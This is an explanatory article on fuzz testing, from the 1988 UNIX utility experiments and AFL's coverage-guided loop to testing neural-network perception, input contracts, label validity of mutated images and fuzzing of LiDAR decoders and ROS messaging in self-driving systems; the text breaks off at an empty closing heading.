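# Fuzz testing of machine learning models and self-driving sensor pipelines

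## What fuzz testing is and why learned models need a different version

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, tests software by running it on large numbers of generated or altered inputs and automatically watching for failures. It began with ordinary programs, where a failure usually means a crash, and security analysts use it to find bugs that an attacker could exploit. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied it to machine learning models, including those that interpret camera images and LiDAR scans in self-driving vehicles. LiDAR sensors measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. In a self-driving vehicle, the worst failure may occur while the software is running normally, for example when its output shows an empty road where a truck is standing.

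### The experiment on UNIX utilities

In autumn 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was working from home over a dial-up line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line kept adding stray characters to what he typed, which crashed text editors and other standard programs. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter he co-wrote, he offered the problem to his graduate class as a project, and one of the three teams that tried it succeeded.

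Miller, Fredriksen and So reported their findings in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), which *Communications of the ACM* published in December 1990. Their program, fuzz, produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, sometimes including control characters and zero bytes. A script fed each stream to a utility, then looked for the "core" file that UNIX writes when a program crashes. They counted a program as hung if it stopped responding or kept printing after its input had ended, and counted any run that neither crashed nor hung as a success.

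They tested 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX, though on one version they tested only csh, a command shell. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Vi and emacs, the most popular editors of the time, were among the utilities that failed. IBM's AIX had gone through commercial product testing but did about as badly as the other versions.

Most of the causes were ordinary programming mistakes. Several programs copied characters into an array without checking whether it was full. The equation formatter eqn was written for 7-bit characters, so it read an 8-bit character as a negative number and used that number to look up a position outside its table. The units program caught its own arithmetic errors, but its error handler only added one to a counter and returned to the faulty line, so the program looped forever.

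Crude fuzz testing still finds bugs. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) repeated it on current systems and crashed or hung 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS.

A pass in these experiments means very little, however. A test's oracle is the rule that decides whether a result is a failure, and under the oracle used here, a program failed only if it crashed or hung. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter gives the example of a Java compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which would pass under this rule.

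### The coverage-guided loop

Another weakness of purely random input is that programs reject most of it early. A database that takes queries will reject random bytes at its first syntax check, so the code after that check goes untested. Modern fuzzers therefore start from valid inputs, change them slightly, and record which parts of the program each test reaches. Coverage is how much of the program the tests have reached in total. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski released in November 2013 while at Google, is one of the most popular fuzzers of this type.

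The tester first compiles the program with a special compiler, which inserts a few extra instructions at every branch point. Then the loop runs:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from its corpus, the stored set of inputs from which it makes new ones. At the start the corpus holds only the seeds, which the tester supplies.
2. It mutates that input. It may flip a few bits, add a small number to a byte, or overwrite some bytes with values that tend to cause trouble, such as −1 or 2,147,483,647. Later it also deletes and duplicates chunks, or splices two inputs together.
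3. It runs the program on the mutated input under a time limit. A run that exceeds the limit counts as a hang.
4. It reads the record that the inserted instructions have left. The record holds every jump from one block of code to another, with a rough count of how often each jump occurred.
5. If the record contains a jump, or a range of counts, that no earlier test produced, the input joins the corpus. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.
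6. If the program crashed or hung in a way that looks new, the fuzzer saves the input so that a programmer can replay the failure. Then it picks again.

The mutations in step 2 come from University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a chapter on AFL's successor. The rule in step 5 comes from AFL++'s own documentation, *Technical Details*. Suppose a program has five blocks of code, A to E, and the seed runs through them in order. A mutated input that runs A, B, C, A, E makes two jumps that the seed didn't, from C to A and from A to E, so the fuzzer keeps it and will mutate it further. This measurement is called feedback, and using it to choose which inputs to keep turns random changes into a search.

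Using feedback to decide which inputs to keep makes a large difference. The AFL++ document compares strategies on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files, starting from a dummy text file. Blind mutation reached 228 blocks of code, while AFL's feedback rule reached 1,765 over a comparable number of cycles. The best input from blind mutation contained the first four bytes of a valid change list. AFL assembled a working list with four separate parts, without any information about the format. The tool's own developer ran this test on a single program, and the project now marks the document as rather outdated, so the exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight. But the 2025 textbook chapter still teaches the same keep-or-discard rule.

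### Where the loop breaks on a neural network

A neural network, such as one that finds vehicles in camera images, is a long series of multiplications and additions on arrays of numbers, with constants set by training. Unlike GNU patch, it multiplies arrays of the same size in the same order whatever the input contains. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), who built *TensorFuzz*, an early coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks, pointed out that the branches in this code depend mostly on the sizes of the arrays and hardly at all on the values in them.

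AFL fails on learned models because the first image exercises nearly all the code that any image will exercise. A second image, whether it shows a truck, thick fog or pure static, produces almost no new jumps, so the fuzzer discards it and nearly every image after it. The corpus barely grows beyond its seeds, and the search reverts to blind mutation.

The crash-or-hang oracle fails as well. A vehicle detector returns an array of numbers that encode boxes, object types and confidence scores. An array with no vehicle in it is as well-formed as one with a truck 40 m ahead, so missing the truck raises no error. Even undefined arithmetic need not stop the program. In standard floating-point arithmetic, dividing zero by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), which can pass through later additions and multiplications without stopping the program. The comparison "is the distance less than 20 m?" is false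 when the distance is NaN, so a braking rule that relies on it does not trigger.

Byte-level mutation also stops being useful. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million bytes, and almost every possible setting of those bytes is static that no camera on a road will produce. Flipping random bits in a photograph of a truck adds specks, but it will practically never produce the effects of rain, low sun or a cracked lens.

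So four parts of the loop need replacing:

| Part | For a UNIX utility | For a model in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Input space: which inputs are worth testing | Any string of bytes | Images and scans that the sensors could deliver on a road, plus the ways in which those data can break |
| Mutation: how to make a new test from an old one | Flip, insert or delete bytes | Changes with a physical or technical meaning, such as fog, a lost packet or a truck moved two metres to the left |
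| Feedback: what earns an input its place in the corpus | A new jump between blocks of code | New activity inside the model, or a closer approach to a collision |
| Oracle: what counts as a failure | A crash or a hang | A rule about what the output means, which is hard to write when nobody knows the correct output for a newly made image |

The rest of the fuzzing loop stays the same. Conventional fuzzing, which looks for crashes, is still the right tool for the ordinary code around the network, because that code branches on its data as much as any parser does.

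### One sensor frame on its way to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped truck. Its front camera and its LiDAR each deliver 10 frames a second, so the car covers 1.5 m between frames. If it can brake at 6 m/s², an assumed figure for firm braking on a dry road, it needs 15²/(2 × 6), or about 19 m, to stop. If the truck comes into view at 60 m, the car has about 41 m, or 27 frames, in which to start braking. An error in one frame uses up 1.5 m of that distance and probably has no other effect, but the same error in 30 frames in a row leads to a collision.

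The layout of the software varies between vehicles, but a LiDAR frame typically takes a route like the following. The sensor sends its measurements in packets, blocks of bytes that hold angles, distances and the strength of each reflection. The driver, a small program specific to that sensor, unpacks the bytes and converts angles and distances into points with x, y and z coordinates. It bundles one full sweep into a message, a data structure with a timestamp and a point count, and passes it to the rest of the software. Preprocessing puts the points into the form that the model expects: it drops those outside the area of interest and sorts the remainder into grid cells. (For a camera frame, it resizes the image and rescales the pixel values.)

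The model turns this array into boxes, such as one for a vehicle 40 m ahead with a confidence of 0.93. Fusion matches the LiDAR's boxes with the camera's and with those from earlier frames, and maintains one list of objects with their positions and speeds. The planner predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds, which here means stopping behind the truck. Control converts that plan into brake pressure, throttle and steering angle. Some newer systems merge several of these stages into one large network, but packets, drivers and messages still come before it, and control still comes after.

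Bad data can enter anywhere along this route. "Malformed input" serves here as the umbrella term for three rather different problems.

Invalid input breaks the format or the stated limits. For example, a LiDAR packet might arrive truncated, with a header that gives its length as 1,200 bytes when only 700 arrived. A device driver that relies on the header reads past the end of the data, the same array error as in 1990. If the driver crashes, other software can at least detect that the data has stopped. If it doesn't crash, it may convert leftover bytes from memory into false points above the road.

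Degraded input has the correct format but represents the world badly. If a stone cracks the camera's lens, every image still has the right size, the right range of pixel values and a fresh timestamp, so it passes through the driver, the message and preprocessing without an error. But the crack runs across the truck in the image, and the model's confidence falls from 0.93 to perhaps 0.3. If fusion ignores boxes below 0.5, it discards the camera's detection of the truck.

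Unfamiliar input is correct data of a kind that was rare or absent in training. For example, a camera and LiDAR might record a truck lying on its side with its roof towards the car. The image is sharp and the LiDAR distances are accurate, but the training data contained few or no trucks in that position. The model may detect no vehicle, or it may draw a box around the truck and give it the wrong label with high confidence.

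The distinction matters because a check that catches one of these will often miss the others. Comparing a packet's length with its header catches the truncated packet but not the crack. An image-quality test might flag the crack, but it will pass a sharp picture of an overturned truck. Some inputs are harder to classify, such as those from a camera that freezes and keeps resending one good image of an empty road with new timestamps. The image was accurate a few seconds ago, but it counts as degraded input here because it no longer represents the road.

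### Neighbouring methods, and where the research has gone

Several other methods also feed bad inputs to models. An adversarial attack computes, often from the model's gradients, a small change to one input that will produce a wrong output. It optimises against a particular model, whereas a fuzzer explores many inputs and builds on the interesting ones, though a fuzzer can use an attack as one of its mutations. A fixed corruption benchmark applies the same distortions, at the same strengths, to the same images every time. That makes it good for comparing two models, but its results don't affect which test comes next. Fault injection breaks a component, for example by cutting off the camera or flipping a bit in memory, to see how the rest of the system copes. It becomes fuzzing when a loop uses the outcomes of earlier faults to choose the next ones.

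A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026 used a similar scope, counting only work with a recognisable fuzzing loop. It covers 125 studies from 2018 to February 2026. Of these, 59 (47.2%) target trained models, 38 (30.4%) the software libraries that models run on, 14 (11.2%) the compilers that translate models into efficient machine code, and 13 (10.4%) whole systems. The remaining study covers both models and systems.

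These labels are somewhat rough. Language models drafted them and people then checked them against the papers. The annotator and the checker initially agreed on only 144 of 208 candidate papers, then settled the rest. Still, a few mislabelled papers could not close a gap of 59 to 13. The whole-system group also includes game-playing agents and applications that use language models, as well as driving systems. Of all 125 studies, 49 reported wrong classifications and only 6 reported a violation of a safety requirement, so there is far more published evidence about when a model mislabels an object than about whether the mistake leads to a crash.

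## Defining the inputs to test

Miller could feed any string of bytes to a UNIX utility because a utility should never crash, whatever the input. A vehicle detector's output has to be judged against its input. It should detect a truck in light fog, but finding none in an image of pure static is not a mistake. Before testing, the tester therefore has to specify which inputs the model should interpret correctly and which the surrounding software should reject.

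### The input contract

An input contract is a written list of conditions that data must meet before a component uses them. Ordinary functions often enforce part of their contract. For example, a square-root function raises an error when it receives a negative number. A learned model enforces almost none of its contract. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that such a model accepts any array of the right shape, so a classifier of animal pictures will label a photograph of a car as some animal.

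The contract should cover the data's format (array shape and number type), units, value ranges and timing, and the relations that should hold within one message and between sensors. The relations catch errors that the simpler clauses miss. Suppose a wrong setting makes the LiDAR driver output feet when the model expects metres. A truck 40 m away then has a distance of 131, which is well within a 200 m limit, so it passes the range check and the car brakes too late. If the sensor is 1.8 m above the road, a clause requiring nearby road points to have a height of about −1.8 would catch the error, because their height in feet is −5.9.

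The table below applies this to the car approaching the stopped truck at 15 m/s. It assumes a LiDAR with 64 beams, 0.4° apart, that fires every 0.2° as it turns, so one sweep holds at most 64 × 1,800 = 115,200 points. The limits are illustrative; in a real contract, they would come from the sensor's data sheet, the training data and the braking distance.

| Clause | Input that breaks it | Required response |
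|---|---|---|
| Camera: array of 1080 × 1920 × 3 whole numbers from 0 to 255 | An extra channel for transparency | Repair: drop the channel |
| Camera: same clause | The last 300 rows are missing | Reject the frame |
| Camera: the frame counter rises by one | 411, then 413 | Continue normally and log the lost frame |
| Camera: the image differs from the previous one | An identical image with a new timestamp | Reject: the camera has frozen |
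| Both: the frame is 0 to 100 ms old | 180 ms old | Continue with reduced confidence |
| Both: same clause | A timestamp in the future | Reject the frame |
| LiDAR: the point count matches the header | The header gives 90,000 points, the array holds 52,000 | Reject the frame |
| LiDAR: 20,000 to 115,200 points | 9,000 points, perhaps because of mud on the cover | Continue with reduced confidence |
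| LiDAR: all coordinates are finite | Twelve scattered points contain NaN | Repair: drop those points |
| LiDAR: distances of 0.5 to 200 m | A few points at 850 m | Repair: drop those points |
| Between sensors: timestamps within 50 ms | 90 ms apart | Continue with reduced confidence |
| Between sensors: LiDAR points land within 4 pixels of the matching edges in the image | A knock has turned the camera by 1° | Continue with reduced confidence, without matching the two sensors' boxes |

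The timing limits follow from the car's speed. An image that is 180 ms old shows the truck 2.7 m farther away than it is now. The software can correct for that only if the timestamp is right.

The last clause concerns calibration, the stored position and angle of each sensor, which fusion uses to match LiDAR points to pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1° turn shifts points near the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. That is more than a quarter of the width of a 2.5 m wide truck at 40 m, which spans about 62 pixels.

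The wording of a check can determine whether it keeps a NaN point. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so the rule "drop the point if its distance exceeds 200 m" keeps a NaN point, while "keep the point only if its distance is at most 200 m" drops it.

Repair is probably the riskiest response, because it removes evidence. If a rule lets the software drop up to 1% of a sweep, the software could delete a whole truck and continue running. One percent of a full sweep is 1,152 points, while a truck 2.5 m wide and 3.5 m high accounts for only about 220 points at 40 m. The limit should therefore apply to small sectors of the sweep instead.

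Some conditions cannot be checked from the data alone. For example, an image with its red and blue channels swapped still satisfies every camera clause in the table. The message needs a field for the channel order, or engineers need to check the order with a known picture.

Software libraries may not fully document the input contracts of their mathematical operations. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) describes models that learn which arguments operations in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, will accept. The models were over 91% accurate on new data, and using them as a filter raised the share of generated inputs that passed from 29.1% to 60.7%. But a contract learned this way describes what the code accepts now, which may include inputs it should refuse.

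### Testing inside and outside the contract

Inputs that satisfy the contract test accuracy, such as whether the model finds the truck. Inputs that break it test rejection, which here means giving the response in the table's last column. Whether the car then slows down or stops in time depends on its fallback behaviour. Rejection is much easier to judge because a script can check for the response the contract requires, whereas judging accuracy requires somebody to know where the truck is.

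A campaign needs both kinds of test and should report them separately. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 tests are truncated frames and NaNs, and the software handles them all correctly. The other 1,000 are foggy images inside the contract, and the model misses the truck in 100 of them. The pooled failure rate is 1%, but the rate on the foggy images is 10%.

The accuracy report also needs the share of in-contract frames that the software rejected. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by rejecting every foggy frame and missing no trucks in the frames it accepted.

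Degraded and unfamiliar inputs often satisfy the whole contract. For example, a sharp photograph of an overturned truck meets every clause above, and the car still has to stop for it. Fuzzers usually make such inputs by altering existing images, which can make the stored label wrong. Invalid inputs don't have this problem.

### When an altered image loses its label

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently label it. "Recognisable" is a clearer word for this. An input can satisfy a contract without being recognisable. A frame of static, for example, can have the correct format. A recognisable image may still have the wrong label. If a fuzzer distorts a handwritten 5 until it looks like a 1 but keeps the label "5", it records a failure when a model correctly classifies the image as a 1.

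They measured how often this happens with five published test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers from which a generative model produces an image. DeepJanus traces a digit as a vector outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws it. Every generator started from images of the digit 5 and produced 100 images that a classifier got wrong for each of two tasks, handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, four of the generators each produced 20 misclassified images from pictures of pizza.

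The study had 220 people label the images, two per image, and left out any image whose two labellers disagreed about whether it was recognisable. Two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, also judged every image. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from the classifier's training images, and the validator rejects any new image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

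The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human verdict on 78%. The house numbers gave the worst results for labels:

| Generator | Accepted by DAIV / SelfOracle | Recognisable to people | Recognisable images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51% / 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 100% | 81% | 46% |
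| DeepJanus | 0% / 1% | 61% | 9% |

On average only 38% of the recognisable house numbers kept their label, which inflates the failure count. Of the 100 supposed failures in Sinvad's row, the assessors agreed on 74, recognised a digit in 67 and still saw a 5 in about 6 images.

The validators misjudged images because they compare an image with the training data and have no access to its meaning. DeepJanus redrew the house numbers in black and white, so the validators rejected nearly all of them, though people could read most. On ImageNet, the autoencoders had learned so many textures that they could rebuild almost anything, so both validators accepted all 80 images. People called 4 of the 20 Sinvad images unrecognisable and disagreed about another 10.

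This was a small study with one starting class per task, and house numbers are very different from road scenes. The percentages shouldn't be generalized to driving, but the same mechanisms probably apply there.

### Remedies

The oldest remedy is to limit how much the pixels may change. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) use a typical rule in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. Let L0 be the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered image, and L∞ the largest change in any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Then:

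- if L0 < α × (number of pixels), L∞ may be anything up to 255;
- otherwise, L∞ must stay below β × 255.

The tester picks α and β between 0 and 1. A mutation may change a few pixels by any amount or many pixels slightly. Li and colleagues also avoid rotation and shear, which can make an image unrecognisable.

This rule suits a small image with one digit in the middle, but it works poorly for road scenes. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, the rule allows any change to about 41,000 pixels of a 1920 × 1080 image. The truck at 40 m covers only about 5,500, so the fuzzer could paint over the whole truck and the label would still count as safe. The rule also caps widespread changes at 51 brightness levels, so it would reject a fog that brightens the dark road by 100 levels, even if any driver could still see the truck.

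*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) drops strict pixel limits because they can exclude weather, blur and changes of lighting. Testers can instead limit the physical quantity behind the change, such as visibility in metres for fog or degrees of tilt for a camera. These limits are easy to check against the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive, but they still have to take the scene into account. If visibility is 50 m and a truck is on the road 60 m away, the image may hold no usable trace of the truck. That image can't fairly test the detector's accuracy, but it is a good test of rejection, because real cars encounter thick fog and should slow down in it. A driving campaign can therefore move unrecognisable but physically possible images to the rejection tests instead of deleting them.

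Generative models can make changes that are hard to write as a formula, such as replacing one street with another, but they may also change the thing that the label refers to. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three types of generative model in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, with 364 human assessors. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, gave the best results. For pizza pictures with small mutation steps, assessors recognised 70 of the 71 misclassified images, and 65 of those still showed a pizza.

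The same type of model did much worse on house numbers. With small steps, it produced 66 misclassified images, of which 15 were recognisable and kept their label. With larger steps, it produced 95, of which only 4 met both conditions. A tester who counted only misclassifications would have chosen the wrong step size.

One partial fix is to limit how far the generator's internal numbers can move from typical values. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), this raised the share of handwritten digits that passed a human check from 44% to 80%, though only two people did the checking and the 44% was 11 images out of 25.

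Automatic validators have improved by using the original image as well as the altered one. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that inspects power lines. The company had photographs from South Korea and used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to them, to test its system for Canadian weather. Only 54.2% of the altered images were usable. Some were complete white-outs, and in others the snowflakes made no sense.

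The tool computes 13 measures of similarity between each original image and its altered version. A small classifier, trained on pairs that people have already checked, uses these measures to accept or reject the altered image. When the classifier's confidence is low, it sends a batch of images to a person and retrains on the answers. When people labelled 19.5% of the images, 96% of the final verdicts were correct. Reaching 99% required people to label 43%. These totals count the human verdicts as correct, so at the 96% setting the classifier was wrong on about 5% of the images it classified without human help. The figures also come from the best of 720 combinations of settings, and a tester could identify that combination only by already knowing all the correct answers.

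*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a validator for driving images altered by diffusion models that wrongly accepted 3% of the images and discarded 18% of the good ones. Discarding good images can be a problem even though a fuzzer can always make more, because a validator that compares images with the training data will tend to discard unfamiliar ones, such as an overturned truck, and these are often the most important tests.

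The remaining option is to have people check the images, which is slow but lets them judge meaning directly. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets assessors answer "Unsure" and reports the share of images that kept their label, the share of "Unsure" answers, and how well the assessors agreed. In the power-line project, ordinary labellers could spot a distorted picture, but only the company's experts could tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the snow was added.

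The validity rate also depends on which images people check. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language and diffusion models to alter images, 299 of 300 altered images kept their label, but only 82.7% of the images that the classifier got wrong were valid. Failures are a biased sample because an image that has lost its object is more likely to be counted as one. A validity rate from randomly chosen images will therefore overstate how many failures are valid. The study's driving images kept their vehicles in all 24 cases on which assessors agreed, but their pedestrians in only 11 of 13.

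A sensible approach for the car and the truck is to set physical limits during mutation, sort the results with an automatic validator, and have people check every distinct failure before it is counted. It's also worth having them check a sample of the results the validator discarded.

### Choosing the seeds

The seeds largely determine which situations the campaign can reach, because mutation usually changes a scene rather than creating a new one. Adding fog or blur to a picture of an empty road, for example, will not put a truck in it.

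According to Vekariya and colleagues, many earlier studies started from a random subset of the available test images. Random sampling tends to miss rare cases. If one frame in 1,000 shows a stopped truck at night, a random sample of 100 frames has about a 90% chance of including no such frame, and readers of the final report won't be able to tell that the case is missing.

Recorded drives are the obvious source of seeds. An hour at 10 frames a second gives 36,000 camera images, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it is better to pick seeds that cover different situations, such as near and distant trucks, upright and overturned trucks, and day and night. The seeds should come from whole drives that the developers kept out of training, because a tester learns very little from a seed if the model has trained on the frame recorded 0.1 s earlier.

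Near misses are worth keeping as a separate group of seeds. They are frames where the detector's confidence barely exceeded the fusion threshold, where camera and LiDAR disagreed, or where a safety driver had to brake. They are efficient seeds because a small mutation can cause a failure. For the same reason, the failure rate among inputs mutated from them is a poor estimate of how often the model fails on ordinary roads.

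Vekariya and colleagues use only seed images that the model classifies correctly, since it already fails on the others without any mutation. For a car, those existing failures belong in the bug list. Some projects also reduce the number of seeds automatically. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, reports that recent work often reuses a test set selected by an earlier optimisation step. If that step ranked images by coverage, the seeds will have the same gaps as the coverage measure.

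A fuzzer can waste much of a broad seed set if its selection rule favors recent inputs. Vekariya and colleagues tested three selection rules, using the full test sets of four image collections as seeds, including one of German traffic signs. They measured the share of seeds that led to at least one failure. The share was 6.99% with TensorFuzz's rule, which draws from the five newest entries in the corpus plus one random entry, so most of the effort goes to descendants of the latest successful inputs.

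DeepHunter, another early fuzzer for neural networks, makes an image less likely to be picked each time it is mutated. With this rule, 64.61% of seeds led to errors. But the count starts at zero for each new descendant, so the descendants of one productive seed can still be picked far more than their share. An alternative rule, which caps the number of mutations per original seed at 100 by default, reached 77.58%. These percentages count seeds rather than distinct faults, so a higher one doesn't prove that the fuzzer found more kinds of error. A very low one does show that most of the collected situations yielded no errors.

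### The same steps for a text model

The contract for a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative might require valid UTF-8, the most common text encoding, and between 1 and 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In UTF-8 the letter "é" takes two bytes, so a review that breaks off between them is invalid, and the software should reject it or replace the broken character. A review of 700 tokens is too long. If the software silently keeps only the first 512, it may lose a closing sentence that reverses the verdict, so it should process the review in parts or mark the result as less certain. A review that ends with "I expected to hate this film, but" meets the contract even though the most important part is missing. An image taken through a cracked lens can likewise meet its contract but lack important detail.

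Mutating text can also change its correct label. Deleting the word "not", for example, can turn a negative review into a positive one. *XMutant* (2025), a fuzzer that uses explanations of a model's decisions to guide its mutations, uses ChatGPT to classify altered reviews as "positive", "negative" or "invalid". The experimenters chose a language model because people's judgements of text are subjective and can be inconsistent. They queried it five times for each review and averaged the results. Repeating the query shows whether the answer is stable, but the model can still make the same mistake each time.

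## Fuzzing the code around the model

In a car, the code that enforces an input contract includes the packet decoders, the image and point-cloud parsers, the messaging software, the preprocessing in front of the model, and the library that does the model's arithmetic. Coverage-guided fuzzing works on these ordinary programs much as it did on GNU patch, and many of their bugs still cause crashes.

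### Where the bugs are in driving software

Most of the public evidence comes from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. In 2020, Joshua Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs in these systems. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they identified 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components, including perception, planning and control.

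*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 1,331 bug fixes, 338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware. The bugs had causes common in all kinds of software, including wrong calculations, missing conditions, misused memory, badly coordinated threads and incorrect settings. Several of the most common types of fix involved path planning, data flow or configuration.

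An oracle that detects only crashes and hangs would catch few of the symptoms on their list, which also includes wrong speeds, poor lane position, wrong predictions of other vehicles' paths, and mishandled obstacles. Chen and colleagues rank crashes as clearly more severe than display errors. In a moving car, though, a controller that keeps running but sets the wrong speed may be more dangerous than one that stops, because other software can detect that a program has stopped.

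Studies that include only single-file fixes leave out the more complex faults. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, which found that failures often span several communicating components even when the fix is in one file. Testing each component alone will therefore miss some failures.

The 2022 survey also covers a study of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that relies heavily on a neural network. Of the 235 bugs studied, 31.48% concerned the interface with particular car models and 25.95% concerned planning and control, so more than half were outside the neural network.

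### A harness for the packet decoder

A LiDAR packet decoder normally runs inside a driver that waits for data from the network. Starting the whole driver for every test would be slow, so the tester writes a harness, a short function that takes an array of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it straight to the decoder. This can run thousands of times a second without a sensor. Setting it up takes five steps:

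1. Record real packets to use as seeds. A few dozen are enough if they cover the sensor's different modes.
2. Copy each test packet into a block of memory of exactly its own size, so that reading even one byte too many crosses the edge of the block.
3. Reset the decoder between tests. Otherwise a crash may depend on an earlier packet, and replaying the saved input won't reproduce it.
4. Deal with the checksum, a number computed from the rest of the packet that reveals transmission errors. Nearly every mutation makes it wrong, so the decoder rejects the packet before reaching the code of interest. The harness can recompute the checksum after each mutation, but some tests should keep the wrong one to check that the decoder rejects it.
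5. Compile the decoder with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer.

AddressSanitizer adds a check before each memory access and surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones. Without it, an operating system typically stops a program only when the program touches memory outside its own pages, which are usually 4,096 bytes each. When the decoder reads the truncated packet, whose header gives 1,200 bytes although only 700 arrived, the 500 extra bytes will often come from the program's own memory, so the decoder turns them into false points and continues. With AddressSanitizer, the program stops at the first byte past the end and prints the line of code responsible.

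The same harness works for image and point-cloud files, where a common mistake is to trust the sizes in the header. If a point-cloud file gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537, the product is 4,295,032,832, which is too big for a 32-bit number and wraps around to 65,536. The parser then reserves memory for 65,536 points but tries to write more than four billion. Random bytes would rarely produce this pair of values, but a fuzzer that overwrites header fields with values near powers of two has a good chance of doing so.

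AddressSanitizer roughly halves a program's speed and raises its memory use, so testers use it in test builds but not in the car's software. It also gives far less information about errors in libraries compiled without it, and it won't detect a decoder that swaps x and y coordinates but accesses only valid memory. To catch that error, the harness needs its own checks, such as comparing the decoded points with those from a second decoder.

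### Changing messages without breaking their types

Downstream of the driver, many robots pass data between programs with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of open-source messaging software and tools. Autoware runs on it. Each program, called a node, publishes messages to named topics and receives messages from other topics. Every message has fixed fields with fixed types, such as a 32-bit whole number or an array of bytes, and ROS is supposed to reject values of the wrong type. A fuzzer that scrambled whole messages would therefore mostly test this type check.

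*RoboFuzz* (Kim and Kim, 2022) avoided this with structure-aware mutation. It picks one field of a message, looks up its type and replaces its value with another of the same type. It may flip bits or add a small number, as AFL does, or insert a value that programs often mishandle, such as NaN, infinity or the largest possible integer. It then publishes the message and checks the robot's behaviour against rules written for that robot. For example, a position can never be NaN, and a drone in take-off mode should not fly sideways.

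They tested four robot applications and ROS itself, and found 30 new bugs. Developers acknowledged 25 and had fixed six by publication. Thirteen bugs were in ROS's own layers, including the type checks that other programs rely on. For instance, assigning −32 to an array of unsigned bytes stored 224 without any warning, so a node receiving the value could not detect the error.

In one of the drone bugs, the flight software had a mode that didn't apply the documented limit on horizontal acceleration, which is 5 m/s² by default. A request for 3,000 m/s² made the drone fly sideways at full speed, and a later request for zero acceleration did not bring it back under control. Tests that stop after one message would miss this lasting loss of control, so the fuzzer should follow each bad message with good ones and check that the system recovers.

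Code coverage was a poor guide because on the drone software it reached 21% in the first 10 minutes and then hardly grew for the rest of the 12-hour run, although the drone was still showing new behaviour. RoboFuzz also favoured messages that increased disagreement between redundant motion sensors or raised the error in the estimated position. With this feedback it triggered one particular bug nine times in 12 hours, compared with twice without it. This comparison covers one bug in one system, so it shows faster rediscovery but gives little evidence about whether the feedback finds more kinds of bug. Writing the checks took a person with college-level knowledge of robotics about two weeks per system.

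Messages can have correct contents and still arrive in the wrong order. Xie, Bai and colleagues, in *ROZZ*, recorded real sensor messages, altered a few values, and also dropped, repeated or reordered messages. They mutated commands and configuration settings as well. Their fuzzer runs several connected nodes at once and keeps a test if any node reaches a new branch. They ran 10 ROS 2 programs for 24 hours each on a simulated robot, with AddressSanitizer switched on:

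| Type of bug | Number found |
|---|---|
| Uncaught exception (an error that no code handles, which ends the program) | 18 |
| Access through an invalid pointer | 11 |
| Access through a null pointer (one that points to nothing) | 6 |
| Use of memory after the program has released it | 5 |
| Buffer or stack overflow | 3 |
| Total | 43 |

The programs' official tests and benchmarks found none of these bugs in the same amount of time. Developers confirmed and fixed 20.

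In one case, a laser scan with a negative time interval crashed the program that steers the robot along its path. The code that processed the scan had an error handler, but it caught a different type of error. Xie and colleagues traced 11 of the 20 confirmed bugs to error handling, and in five of those the program made the correct check but responded wrongly. A rejection test therefore has to check both whether the software detects bad input and how it responds.

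A later fuzzer, R2D2, uses the running state of ROS to guide its fuzzing. *Enhancing ROS System Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* (2024) reports that R2D2 found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in ROS and its applications, six of which developers had fixed, and covered substantially more code than RoboFuzz.

### NaN in a braking rule

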